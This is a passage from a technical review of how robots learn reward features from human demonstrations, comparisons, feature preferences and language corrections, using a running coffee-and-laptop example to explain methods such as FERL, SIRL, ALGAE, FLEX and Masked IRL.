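Ngui, McBeth and colleagues at the University of Illinois later tested the feature-learning half of FERL in *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration* (2024), adapting the published code to a different arm, the UR5e. They taught it height above the table, closeness to a laptop and closeness to a person, both by moving the real arm and by dragging a virtual one while wearing a headset. For each feature they collected 20 traces and trained on random sets of ten, using a network the same size as in the original experiments.

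FERL learned recognisable versions of all three features from both kinds of trace, with broadly similar errors. The laptop feature had a lower average error with the virtual arm. Ngui and colleagues attribute this to a translucent column they displayed above the laptop, which showed the teacher where to start a trace. When the real arm is held high over the table, the teacher can't easily judge whether its hand is directly above the laptop.

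The learned feature for closeness to a person covered a wider area than the ground-truth formula. The researchers suggest that the teacher wanted more distance than the formula allowed for. If so, part of the measured error came from that difference, and the robot may have learned what the teacher meant. The researchers gave all the traces themselves, so the study supports FERL's use on another robot by another expert team but provides no evidence about novices.

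In their October 2026 comparison, Ngui and colleagues also tested FERL and their three network designs in a simpler scene, with only a laptop to avoid. All four methods learned the feature from ordinary traces in which the robot moved, though one of the new designs needed more traces than the others. FERL was therefore competitive with methods five years newer on the kind of traces it was designed for.

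As in the scene with the extra cup, FERL failed when the teacher moved the laptop instead of the robot. Its error remained high, but it had some success on two other measures, which scored how well a method picked out states with a true feature value of at least 0.4 and whether it ranked states in the right order. These scores indicated that FERL had learned small regions of high values directly above the laptop. Two of the new designs instead assigned high values to far too wide an area. Only the design that receives each object's position relative to the hand learned much the same feature from both kinds of trace.

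Ngui and colleagues plot the errors without giving numbers, so the size of these differences is hard to state. They ran each test with five random seeds. Neither Illinois study includes ME-IRL or builds a complete reward from several features, so the evidence that taught features lead to better rewards than demonstrations do still comes mainly from the experiments by Bobu and colleagues.

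## Can a robot learn features from comparisons?

To teach with feature traces, the owner has to know what she wants to teach and steer the arm herself. Judging behaviour on a screen is less demanding. Researchers have asked people which trajectories are alike, which one is better, why it is better, and in which situation the robot treats a feature with more care. Answers to the first two questions can give a robot features it lacks, while the other two questions rely on features that somebody has already supplied.

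### Which two are alike?

*SIRL* (Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning; Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) asks a person to pick the two most similar of three trajectories. It uses three because a person shown only two would first have to decide how alike they must be to count as similar.

Suppose one route passes to the left of the laptop, another passes to the right, and a third runs between them, over the keyboard. Measured by coordinates, the middle route is closer to each detour than the detours are to each other. An owner who cares about the laptop will still pair the two detours as the most similar. Her answer suggests that whether the arm passes over the laptop matters more than which side it takes, and she can give that answer without mentioning the laptop or realising that it guided her choice.

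A neural network learns from such answers by turning each trajectory into an *embedding*, a short list of numbers. Let d be the squared distance between two embeddings. If the owner picks τ₁ and τ₂ as alike and leaves τ₃ out, the loss is

L = max(d(τ₁, τ₂) − d(τ₁, τ₃) + α, 0) + max(d(τ₂, τ₁) − d(τ₂, τ₃) + α, 0).

Each half is a *triplet loss*, which compares an anchor with one example that should be near it and one that should be far away. It reaches zero when the far example is further than the near one by at least the margin α. The owner's answer doesn't single out an anchor, so each of the two similar trajectories takes that role once. With α = 1 and embeddings of a single number, training might go like this:

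| | Before training | Part-way | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the left detour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding of the right detour | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Embedding of the route over the laptop | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Loss with the left detour as anchor | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss with the right detour as anchor | 4 | 1.75 | 0 |

Partway through, the left detour is already in the right place relative to the others, but the right detour is still closer to the route over the laptop than to the left detour. The second half of the loss corrects this.

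The answers don't show whether the owner wants the cup near the laptop or far from it. To learn that, the robot asks her which of two trajectories she prefers and trains a reward network that takes the embedding as input. Bobu and colleagues see learning the embedding separately from the reward as an advantage, because the embedding can stay the same when the reward changes. For example, the same person may want a full mug kept away from the laptop but an espresso kept close to it to leave the table clear.

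The researchers tested the method on a small grid world and on a simulated Jaco arm, whose trajectories had 21 states of 97 numbers each, or 2,037 inputs. A simulated person answered between 100 and 1,000 similarity questions using four true features. To check whether an embedding contained those features, the researchers froze it and fitted a linear regression to predict the features from it. They also trained rewards for 20 simulated preferences on top of each embedding and measured how many new choices the rewards predicted correctly.

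With 1,000 answers, SIRL did better on both measures than embeddings trained on the same number of preference answers and a network trained to compress and reconstruct trajectories without human input. With only 100 answers on the arm, its rewards were no better than chance. An untrained, random embedding often beat those trained on preferences, probably because the preference-trained networks had learned patterns that fit their training rewards but were misleading for new ones.

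The grid world's 19 inputs were the arm's coordinates at nine moments, plus one final angle. They did not include object positions, which matters for the coffee task because the network could learn where the laptop was but could not respond if the laptop moved.

Ten people, mostly with technical backgrounds, each answered 100 similarity questions about the simulated arm. The researchers pooled all 1,000 answers to train one embedding. It predicted the true features with about half the error of a random embedding (p < .0001). Rewards trained on it also predicted participants' own preferences better (p = .0246), but the improvement was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants judged similarity differently when they changed the viewing angle, and some didn't know how to answer when one pair matched in height and another in distance from the laptop.

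The study doesn't show that similarity questions reveal features people can't name. It had only two features, height above the table and closeness to the laptop. Bobu and colleagues described both to participants beforehand and acknowledge that in doing so they "almost 'engineered'" what people paid attention to. A test with people who already live with a robot would be more informative.

An embedding is also harder to use than a set of features. The loss depends only on distances, and rotating all the embeddings together leaves every distance unchanged. A two-number embedding might therefore hold closeness to the laptop in one number and height in the other, or a mixture of both in each. Both versions get the same score on the regression test. But with the mixture, the owner can't interpret either number, and the robot can't offer her a separate weight for closeness to the laptop.

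### Which one do you prefer?

A robot could skip the similarity questions and learn features directly from preferences. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) did this for a simulated car. They started with four hand-coded features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading along the road and avoiding a second car. They added a fifth feature, which a small neural network computed from the car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance to the other car.

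The robot predicts each choice with the noisily rational model for two options. If it gave probability P to the option the person chose, the loss is −log P. (The formula printed in the paper has a sign error, but the paper clearly describes a cross-entropy loss.) Suppose the robot's only feature is path length, and it compares a detour with an equally long route over the laptop. It gives each a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 0.69 whichever the owner picks. If the network learns a feature that lowers the reward of the route over the laptop by 2, the probability of the detour rises to 0.88, and the loss when the owner chooses it falls to 0.13.

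Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions about how the car should drive. Katz and colleagues used 70 of each driver's answers to train networks and the other 30 to choose among them, then tested the rewards on 75 new questions. Adding the learned feature to the hand-coded ones improved prediction by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers. The exception was the driver whose choices the hand-coded features already predicted best. The best trajectories were almost identical for nearly all drivers when the reward used only hand-coded features, but they varied more with the learned feature, as one would hope if people have different driving styles.

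Katz and colleagues plotted the new feature. For one driver, it peaked when the car pointed straight down the road, dropped near the other car and outside the lanes, and was highest just to the other car's left. They interpreted this as the driver wanting to keep up with traffic. The method still relied on people to choose the network's inputs carefully. Because the network received only the distance between the cars, the feature could not reflect which one was in front. When the researchers added an input that captured this, the feature showed that the driver preferred to be in front.

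The learned feature combined heading, speed and collision avoidance, which the hand-coded features already covered. The training objective doesn't prevent this overlap. Multiplying a flexible network by a weight gives another flexible network, so the "feature" is in effect a neural-network reward that corrects errors in the hand-coded part. Without the small set of inputs and the hand-coded features, learning features and weights together from choices would face the same ambiguity as learning a reward from raw state.

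Well-chosen questions can reduce that ambiguity. If the robot can't tell whether its owner avoids the laptop or the left side of the table, her answer to a question with the laptop on the left gives it no information. With the laptop on the right, her answer gives it an average of 0.16 *bits* of the 1 bit it needs to tell which she avoids.

Katz and colleagues found that picking the most informative question could leave a person choosing between a car that repeatedly crashed and one that left the road and reversed. They instead showed pairs of trajectories, each the best under a different plausible set of weights, and kept the two sets far enough apart that the trajectories visibly differed. Merker and colleagues still chose their questions about neglected features by how informative they were, but in simulation they drew both options from a prepared collection of smooth trajectories.

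### What made it better?

Even a well-chosen comparison has only two possible answers. Peng, Sun and colleagues (*Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, 2024) get more information from each comparison by also asking about features. In their example task, a person compares two mushrooms, says which has the better colour, smell and so on, and describes which features they based the choice on.

The training loss is a weighted average of the usual loss on choices between whole examples and the same loss applied to each feature separately. Equal weighting worked best. Peng and colleagues also use the person's description of what mattered to create more training data. They assume that a feature the person didn't mention made no difference to that choice, so they swap its values between the two options and record the same preference again.

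In the coffee example, the detour has closeness and length totals of (0, 5), and the route over the laptop has totals of (2, 4). For simplicity, suppose that each weight is a whole number from −2 to 2, which gives 25 possible pairs, and that the owner makes no mistakes. If she says she chose the detour because of closeness, the robot swaps the lengths and adds a comparison between totals of (0, 4) and (2, 5), in which she still prefers the option that avoids the laptop.

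| What the owner tells the robot | What it implies about the weights | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 25 |
| She prefers the detour | Length weight > 2 × closeness weight | 11 |
| She prefers it because of closeness | Also, length weight < −2 × closeness weight | 8 |

The reason rules out only three more pairs, but these include the two in which she doesn't care about the laptop and simply likes long routes, an explanation that a choice without a reason can't rule out.

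The effect grows quickly with the number of features. With six features that each differ by one unit between the options, and weights in the same range, there are 15,625 possible combinations of weights. The owner's choice alone narrows these to 6,937. If the owner also names one feature, the robot can swap the other five in 31 ways, and only 12 combinations fit every resulting comparison.

Such a strong inference is also risky. An owner might have a weight of −2 on closeness to the laptop and −1 on each of two other features. She could truthfully name the laptop as her reason, but the robot would record a preference in some swapped comparisons where she is indifferent. Peng and colleagues swapped only values that appeared in the comparison, which is more cautious than treating the unmentioned features as irrelevant everywhere. The noisily rational model also makes a conflicting combination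 improbable rather than impossible.

In simulation, the full method reached an accurate reward with fewer examples than plain choices did, and its advantage was largest when only one of six features affected the reward. The researchers then had 36 people answer 30 questions each, with 12 people for each type of question, and found a similar pattern. But the participants worked from reward functions the researchers gave them, not their own tastes, and were taught to calculate how tasty each mushroom was. This probably made the relevant features easier to name than they would be in a kitchen.

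People who compared every feature found it harder to describe their preferences than people who gave only choices (p = .02), and they took longer (p = .03). Oddly, people who compared every feature and also wrote a description showed neither difference. Peng and colleagues suggest that describing what matters is more natural than rating everything, but this group did both. With 12 people in each group, differences between the participants are at least as likely an explanation.

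In later work, people explain their choices in ordinary language. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, 2026) reports up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of other methods when the test data differ from the training data, which is when spurious correlations do the most harm.

Peng and colleagues assume that the robot already has the features and that the reward is a weighted sum of them, so the robot can't learn a missing feature from the answers to their questions.

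### When does a feature matter?

A robot may have the right feature and still misjudge its importance, which can change with context. Distance from the stove matters when the stove is hot but hardly at all when it is cold. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, argue that the person's underlying preference for safety over speed stays the same, and that the heat changes only the *salience* of the distance, or how much it matters.

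Their method keeps the two apart. For each ordinary feature φᵢ, a network computes a *calibrated feature* φ′ᵢ from the value of φᵢ and the full state, including properties such as the stove's heat. The reward is a weighted sum of the calibrated features:

R(s) = θ₁φ′₁(s) + θ₂φ′₂(s) + …

The weights θ hold the stable preference, and the calibrated features hold the effects of context. For their simulated people, the researchers wrote a formula for how well the robot respects the stove at a given distance. Distance and heat both run from 0 to 1, and the formula gives these values:

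| Stove heat | Distance 0.5 | Distance 0.7 | Distance 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off (0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium (0.5) | 0 | 0.39 | 1 |
| High (1) | 0 | 0 | 0.61 |

Suppose the owner puts a weight of 2 on this feature, and the extra travel in moving from a distance of 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the reward by 1. With the stove off, staying close gives a reward of 2 and moving away gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the robot stays close. On high heat, staying close gives 0 and moving away gives 1.22 − 1 = 0.22, so the robot moves away. No single weight on plain distance could produce both choices.

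To learn a calibrated feature, the robot shows the owner two states and asks in which one it better respects that feature, given the context. She can also answer that they are equal. If y is 1 when she picks s, 0 when she picks s′ and 0.5 when she calls them equal, the loss is

−y log P(s ≻ s′) − (1 − y) log P(s′ ≻ s),

with P computed from the calibrated values as in FERL. An "equal" answer pulls the two values together. Two states with the stove off, one near it and one far away, would teach the network that distance makes no difference there. The researchers gave "equal" answers ten times the weight of others.

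They tested this with a simulated arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil. The method received 100 answers about context when only one feature depended on it, and 300 when all three did. The robot then had to learn new rewards from a few preferences between states. The baseline was a network trained on the same number of preference answers from 1, 10, 25 or 50 simulated rewards. These figures show how often the learned rewards predicted new choices correctly, against the best version of the baseline:

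| Task | Features that depend on context | Calibrated, 5 preferences | Baseline, 5 preferences | Calibrated, 10 preferences | Baseline, 10 preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Distance from the stove | 80.2% | 65.3% | 84.1% | 69.8% |
| Block | All three | 80.8% | 74.2% | 84.8% | 77.3% |
| Cup | All three | 80.7% | 71.4% | 82.4% | 72.6% |
| Utensil | All three | 79.3% | 75.4% | 82.3% | 77.5% |

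The largest gain, 14.9 percentage points, is in the top row and is the source of the paper's claim of up to 15%. When only one feature depended on context, the method was told which one, so it could use all 100 questions on that feature. The gains of about 4 to 10 points with all three features are a better guide to what the separation itself achieves. Each new reward also requires five or ten preferences, after the 100 to 300 answers needed for the calibrated features.

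The networks did not learn that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off. The researchers drew heat at random from a continuous range, so the questions almost never included a stove that was completely off, which is the case a person would probably mention first. The stove, laptop and person also stayed in the same places throughout, so it is unclear whether the calibrated features would still work if someone rearranged the room.

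In the study, 12 people aged 22 to 65 taught a simulated robot how a stove's heat should affect its distance from the stove and how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person. They answered 100 questions for each feature, which the researchers expected to take eight to ten minutes. Each then explored four unlabelled models and rated how well they captured the preference, on a scale from 4 to 28. The plain feature averaged 12.3, while models trained on 25, 50 and 100 answers averaged 19.4, 22.3 and 22.7. All three trained models scored significantly higher than the plain feature, and the model trained on 50 answers scored higher than the one trained on 25, but the last 50 answers added little.

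Before starting, participants wrote down what they wanted. Seven of the 12 wanted more distance from a hotter stove, and the others each had their own version. One wanted the hand never to enter a fixed circle around the stove. Only six shared the general preference about sharp utensils. This variety suggests that a designer couldn't program one rule for everybody. However, the ratings are people's opinions of a picture of the learned feature. The study didn't use the feature to learn a reward or move a robot.

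### Effort, interpretation and prior knowledge

| Question | Answers in the study with people | Can the owner interpret what the robot learned? | Must she already know the feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which two are alike? | 100 per person, pooled across ten people | Not from the individual numbers | No |
| Which do you prefer? | 100 per person | Only partly, by studying plots | No |
| Which do you prefer, and why? | 30 per person | Yes, each weight belongs to a known feature | Yes |
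| Where does the robot respect this feature better? | 100 per feature, with little gain after 50 | Yes, for one feature at a time | Yes |

The numbers of answers are not directly comparable, because the tasks differed and judging three trajectories takes more thought than judging two still scenes. Bobu and colleagues regard hundreds of similarity questions as acceptable because the answers can help the robot learn many later rewards, but an owner who only wants her laptop kept dry would benefit little from that reuse.

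Learned features are usually easier to interpret when the person already knows which features matter to her. If the owner names a feature, the robot can show her what it has learned about that feature, and she can say whether it is right. If she only compares trajectories, she doesn't need to name what she cares about, but the function the robot learns has no name either, so she has to judge it by the behaviour it produces. Feature traces require her to name the feature, but they can teach the robot a feature it has never had, which questions about reasons and contexts can't do.

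A robot could also combine these methods. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest that something like a feature trace could provide dense data in a single important context, such as when the stove is off. Similarity questions might help earlier, when the robot's confidence is low and the owner can't say what is wrong. None of the four studies compared its questions with feature traces, so we don't know which would teach a robot about the laptop with the least effort.

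## Can language tell a robot which features matter?

When the owner carries her coffee around the laptop, the robot has to guess which aspect of the scene made her take that path. If she also says "don't spill coffee on my laptop", the robot can set aside explanations that involve the left side of the table or a preference for curved paths. It may also infer her reason, that coffee ruins electronics, which applies equally to a phone.

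The sentence is not yet a feature, because it doesn't mention distance or that a cup is most dangerous directly above the keyboard. Filling these gaps takes general knowledge, which a language model acquires by learning to predict a large body of text. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) used this knowledge in imitation learning, where it helped highlight the important parts of a scene and hide the irrelevant ones. Later methods use it to build rewards.

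### Proposing one feature at a time

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, combine a language model with maximum entropy IRL. Their method, ALGAE, needs demonstrations and a short description of the task, but no corrections in words. The robot starts with a single feature, distance to the goal, and repeats these steps:

1. Fit the feature weights to the demonstrations.
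2. Plan the best trajectory under the resulting reward.
3. Compare it with one of the person's demonstrations, and stop if the two are close enough.
4. Otherwise, show the language model both trajectories, the scene and the list of known features, and ask for one new feature that explains what the person did better.
5. Ask the model for code that computes this feature from raw state, and add the feature to the set.

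In the coffee example, a robot whose only feature is distance to the goal plans the route over the laptop, while the owner demonstrates the detour. Because her path bends away from the laptop, the model outputs distance to the laptop as a new feature. Once the robot has that feature and a weight for it, it also plans the detour, and the loop ends. Adding features one at a time keeps the set small, which limits how many weights must be learned from a few demonstrations.

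ALGAE uses the comparison in step 3 to decide whether a feature is still missing. In the experiments, it measured the distance between the two trajectories' totals on the ground-truth features. The route over the laptop has closeness and length totals of (2, 4) and the detour has (0, 5), so the distance is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2. After the robot switches to the detour, the distance is 0. But a robot that could compute the ground-truth features wouldn't need to learn them. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that in practice a person would watch the robot and judge whether it behaves as desired. ALGAE can propose a missing feature without human help, but the published tests don't show that it can detect by itself that one is missing.

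The experiments covered three small mazes and a simulated Jaco arm carrying coffee. Peng and colleagues scored each learned reward by the trajectory it led to, on a scale where 0 is the worst trajectory and 1 the best. They also changed the scene between training and testing, including by moving the laptop, which the reward tests of FERL had not done. These are the arm's scores after the relevant object had moved:

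| What the person cares about | ALGAE | Model lists all features at once | Model also sets the weights | Reward from raw state | Random trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Height above the table | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Keeping the cup upright | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Distance from a person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

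The laptop result is strong, but the others are weaker. The gap for table height is within the standard errors from three random seeds, and for distance from a person ALGAE only ties with a language model that was given no demonstrations. In the mazes, ALGAE scored 0.99 or 1.00 throughout, while the two versions that relied on the language model alone scored 0.72 to 0.90 and tended to include irrelevant features.

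The raw-state reward did no better than chance when the laptop was moved, but it had only a few demonstrations to learn from. The language model's choice of features for the arm was also easy. The request described a person, a laptop and a tabletop and included a reminder that the arm's orientation might matter, which left very few plausible features, including all four correct ones.

Tests on Spot, a legged robot with an arm, used more cluttered scenes. A person steered the robot three times for each task, such as holding a watering can at the right height above a plant pot. ALGAE's lead over the language-only reward was larger than in simulation, because the language model working alone included the robot's position relative to every object in the room.

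### Three ways a feature set can be wrong

ALGAE can only add features, which helps when a feature set is *incomplete*, meaning that it lacks something the person cares about. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) argues that a feature set can go wrong in two other ways. It can be *over-specified*, meaning that it contains something she doesn't care about, or it can be at the wrong level of abstraction, as when the robot avoids laptops and she wants it to avoid electronics. The paper's method, FLEX, has one operation for each of the three errors: ADD, MASK and GENERALIZE.

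Suppose the robot's only feature so far is closeness to a wooden bowl. Its owner watches it and types a correction: "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!"

| Operation | What the language model has to decide | Its answer | Feature set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADD | Do the current features cover what she said? If not, which feature would? | No; closeness to the laptop | Bowl, laptop |
| GENERALIZE | What is the intent behind her words, and which features can it broaden? | To keep liquid off devices it could damage; laptop becomes electronic objects | Bowl, electronic objects |
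| MASK | Does the robot need this feature? (asked once for each) | Bowl no, electronic objects yes | Electronic objects |

The order matters because GENERALIZE needs the feature that ADD has just created as input, and MASK should evaluate features in their final form. The language model also writes the code for each new or broadened feature. The robot then fits the weights to demonstrations by maximum entropy IRL, so the owner still has to show it how strongly to avoid electronics.

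GENERALIZE depends on how objects are labeled. The simulated laptop had the labels "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic", and the phone had "lightweight", "metal" and "electronic". The language model has to choose "electronic", which fits the owner's reason, over "metal", which doesn't, although both labels apply to both devices. It may use only properties listed in the scene description, so the robot could not have formed the right feature if "electronic" had been missing.

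### Does editing beat adding?

The researchers built seven scenarios in a 9 × 9 grid, one for each combination of operations. In the kitchen version, the robot had to avoid a stove and a kettle, with a fridge as a distraction. The correction was "Don't burn yourself on the stove." They compared FLEX with ALGAE, with a method that masks the irrelevant features in an exhaustive list, and with a single request for a complete new feature set. Scores again run from 0 to 1.

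| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | Masking a full list | Single request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalize | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalize | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalize | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

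FLEX had or tied for the best score in every row. The researchers designed the scenarios around its operations, so the scores are better evidence that the operations work as intended than that owners' corrections will require them. ALGAE can't remove anything, but it still scored 0.95 when only masking was needed. Good demonstrations can give an irrelevant feature a weight near zero, so a surplus feature is often the least harmful of the three errors.

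The researchers also ran each operation separately 105 times. ADD made a wrong edit in 8.6% of trials, GENERALIZE in 5.7% and MASK in 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would include at least one wrong edit. The high scores suggest that some of these errors do little harm, or that a later operation repairs them.

All the FLEX experiments used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, although the paper appeared in 2026. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but they would help the competing methods too. The single request averaged 0.80 over the seven scenarios, ahead of ALGAE and of masking a full list, and it has the most to gain from a better model. It is unknown how much of its lead FLEX would keep.

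### Five corrections in a row

Corrections accumulate over months of use, so the researchers also tested sequences of five on a simulated Franka arm. In the coffee version, the user really wants the robot to avoid electronics:

1. Only a bowl is on the table. The user mistakenly thinks that it matters and types "Go near the bowl."
2. A laptop appears: "Don't spill on my laptop."
3. The bowl now overlaps with the laptop and draws the arm towards it: "Wait, ignore the bowl now."
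4. A phone lies where the laptop is. The arm avoids both, so the user is satisfied.
5. The laptop is gone, and the arm carries coffee over the phone: "Don't spill on my phone too."

In the fourth stage, the robot behaves perfectly but uses the wrong feature. It does not represent the phone and avoids it only because the laptop is in the same place. A person watching the robot would not have noticed this, which is a problem for ALGAE's suggestion that a person should judge when the feature set is complete.

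In parallel sequences, the arm carried a lit candle near tissues and paper towels, and a bowling ball near a wineglass and a plate. After each correction, the researchers tested the reward on all five stages. FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept it, apparently because GENERALIZE could broaden "laptop" to "electronics" before the phone appeared. The other methods got worse with more corrections because they picked up spurious features and fitted the latest stage at the expense of the others.

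Twelve people, five of them with little or no experience with robots, then typed their own corrections. Each person used FLEX, ALGAE and masking from a full list, with a different task for each method. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for performing the task (p = .035), understanding what they intended (p = .006) and leaving other parts of the task alone (p = .047). The only significant difference between FLEX and masking was in understanding (p = .031). Ratings for ease of use and collaboration did not differ significantly.

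The researchers assigned each preference in advance instead of asking participants for their own, and showed them the target trajectory next to the robot's current one. Participants watched a simulation because some of the competing methods made the arm move erratically. In a separate test, the researchers combined the participants' typed corrections with expert demonstrations on the real arm, and FLEX again learned the reward by the end of the sequence. The study is good evidence that FLEX can cope with the way people phrase things, but it didn't test how FLEX copes with people's own preferences.

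### Masking the raw state

Language can also help a network that learns its reward from raw state. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, described a coffee-carrying scene with 19 numbers and asked a language model which of them matter for an instruction. For "Stay away from the laptop", the mask should keep the positions of the hand and the laptop. A second term in the training loss then discourages the network from using the rest:

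L = L_IRL + λ Σ |r(s with noise added to one irrelevant number) − r(s)|,

where r is the reward network, the sum runs over states and irrelevant numbers, and λ sets how much the term counts. If moving the person slightly changes the reward by 0.3, the loss rises by 0.3λ. If moving the laptop has the same effect, there is no penalty.

A simpler method would set every irrelevant number to zero, but then one mistake by the language model permanently removes information. This hard version performed poorly with masks from a language model. The soft version, which uses a penalty instead, stayed reliable because the demonstrations can outweigh a misplaced penalty.

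In simulation, one network took the instruction as an extra input and learned many preferences. The method needed on average 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than a network given the instruction but no mask. On a real arm, Hwang and colleagues used 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, covering 50 preferences. They measured regret, here the gap in ground-truth reward between the chosen trajectory and the best one available. Masks made by the language model reduced regret by 44.8% compared with using no masks, and correct masks supplied by the researchers reduced it by 59.4%.

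The quality of a mask depends on the instruction. *Precision* is the share of kept numbers that are relevant, and *recall* is the share of relevant numbers that the mask keeps.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear ("Stay away from the laptop") | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Ambiguous ("Stay away" or "Laptop") | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified using the demonstration | 0.71 | 0.88 |

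A language model clarifies an instruction by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the owner says only "Stay away" and her path bends around the laptop, the model can infer that she means the laptop. It found the intended instruction 76.4% of the time. Clarification removed many irrelevant numbers, but it occasionally hid a relevant one, which slightly lowered recall.

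A mask can't resolve every ambiguity in the coffee task. It rules out a reward for avoiding the lamp beside the laptop, because the lamp's position is irrelevant to the instruction, but it can't rule out a reward for staying on the right of the table, which depends only on the hand's position, and the mask has to keep that. The robot therefore still needs demonstrations with the laptop moved, and the network still has to learn to compute distance. FLEX avoids this work by having the language model write the distance function.

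### Which objects count as alike?

A robot might get its features from pretrained vision and language models. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) trains a small network to predict rewards from their outputs. But the network learns from existing reward functions, so someone must already have written the rewards that IRL is supposed to infer.

Pretrained models also have built-in measures of which things are similar. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) illustrates this with a robot that has learned to pack a paintbrush for an art class and later finds modelling clay, a dish scrubber and a toothbrush. The scrubber looks most like the paintbrush, while the toothbrush has the most similar name. The clay is the closest match if the person is packing art supplies, but none of the three belongs if the person is setting aside painting supplies.

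GIFT has a language model infer the intent from pairs of preferred and non-preferred trajectories. When a new object appears, the model judges whether it plays the same role as a familiar one. If so, the robot evaluates the scene as if the familiar object were there, without changing the learned reward. In four simulated tasks with over 50 new objects, GIFT did better than matching objects by appearance or by words.

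For the coffee task, GIFT might output "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics". This is more precise than "avoid laptops" because it lets the robot carry a dry book over the keyboard. However, the language model receives the trajectories as feature values with written descriptions, so somebody must already have supplied the features. GIFT extends them to new objects but does not discover the aspect of the scene that matters.

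### Starting from objectives

The methods so far start from a robot's mistake or a person's demonstration. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, start from a written task description and keep asking why each objective in it matters. In their driving example, avoiding traffic matters because it saves time, so "minimise time" is the *fundamental objective*. The designer then picks a measurable quantity to represent it, here trip duration.

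This usually produces more measurements than the reward needs. Shi and Knox draw a graph of which measurements cause which others and assign each a penalty for selecting it. A measurement counts as covered if the designer selects it or if all its direct causes are covered. A standard network-flow algorithm then finds an exact solution for covering everything that matters with the lowest total penalty.

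Suppose the owner's fundamental objective is a dry laptop. Tilting the cup or moving it fast can spill coffee, which reaches the laptop if the cup is close. Suppose also that tilt, speed and closeness each take 1 unit of effort to measure, the amount spilled takes 4, and the coffee on the laptop takes 10.

| Selected measurements | Cost |
|---|---|
| Coffee on the laptop | 10 |
| Amount spilled, closeness | 5 |
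| Tilt, speed, closeness | 3 |

The minimum cover is tilt, speed and closeness, a plausible feature set for this task. But the reward is a weighted sum of these features, so it penalises tilt equally everywhere, even though tilting the cup wets the laptop only when the two are close. It therefore can't reproduce the objective it replaced. Shi and Knox expect the features themselves to account for such interactions, but the selection step doesn't create a feature that combines tilt with closeness.

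To set the weights, the person chooses between pairs of hypothetical outcomes, such as a shorter trip with a bumpier ride. Each answer excludes part of the space of possible weights, and the algorithm picks the next pair to cut the remaining space roughly in half. Ten answers would leave about a thousandth of it. The method is efficient because the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of features, but it treats each answer as certain, so one careless answer can permanently exclude the true weights. The noisily rational model would only make them less probable. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so nobody yet knows whether non-experts could follow the procedure.

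### When the code computes something else

A language model can name the right feature but write the wrong function for it. FLEX and ALGAE both have the language model write code that averages over objects of the same type. In the FLEX example for the arm, the code adds up the amount by which the hand is closer than 0.4 metres to an object in each state, then divides the total by the number of matching objects.

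Suppose two states of a trajectory lie directly above the laptop, the feature's weight is −5 and a detour has a penalty of 2. If the laptop is the only electronic object, the feature's value is 0.8 and the penalty for passing over it is 4, so the robot takes the detour. If three more devices lie elsewhere on the table, the feature's value for the same path is 0.2 and the penalty is 1, so the robot carries the coffee over the laptop. Using the closest device instead of an average over all devices would prevent this. The coffee tests had only a laptop and a phone to protect, so they were unlikely to reveal the problem.

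People can at least inspect code, unlike the weights of a network. *GRACE* (2025) gives this as a main reason for having a language model write the entire reward function as a Python program, which it refines against expert demonstrations. But the laptop's owner may not read Python, and someone who does would see nothing wrong with an average. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, points out that such programs also need a symbolic description of the scene. If the robot fails to recognise the laptop in its camera images, the code has no laptop position to use.

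### Common preferences and personal ones

A language model's general knowledge is about what people usually want. The published experiments mostly test widely shared preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. If an owner wants her laptop protected but uses an old phone as a coaster, GENERALIZE would keep coffee away from the phone too. The FLEX and ALGAE papers both acknowledge that their methods fail when a person's wishes differ from what the model predicts. Such differences may be common, judging by how much people disagreed about sharp utensils in the study by Forsey-Smerek and colleagues.

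A robot could ask the person when it is unsure. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) looks for pairs of demonstrations that differ in ways the instruction doesn't explain. A language model lists preferences that could account for the difference and gives each a probability. If the probabilities are too evenly spread, the robot asks the person. For example, if the robot is told to fetch "my favourite mug" and there are four mugs, the model might give each a probability of 25%. The robot would then ask, because equal probabilities mean the most uncertainty.

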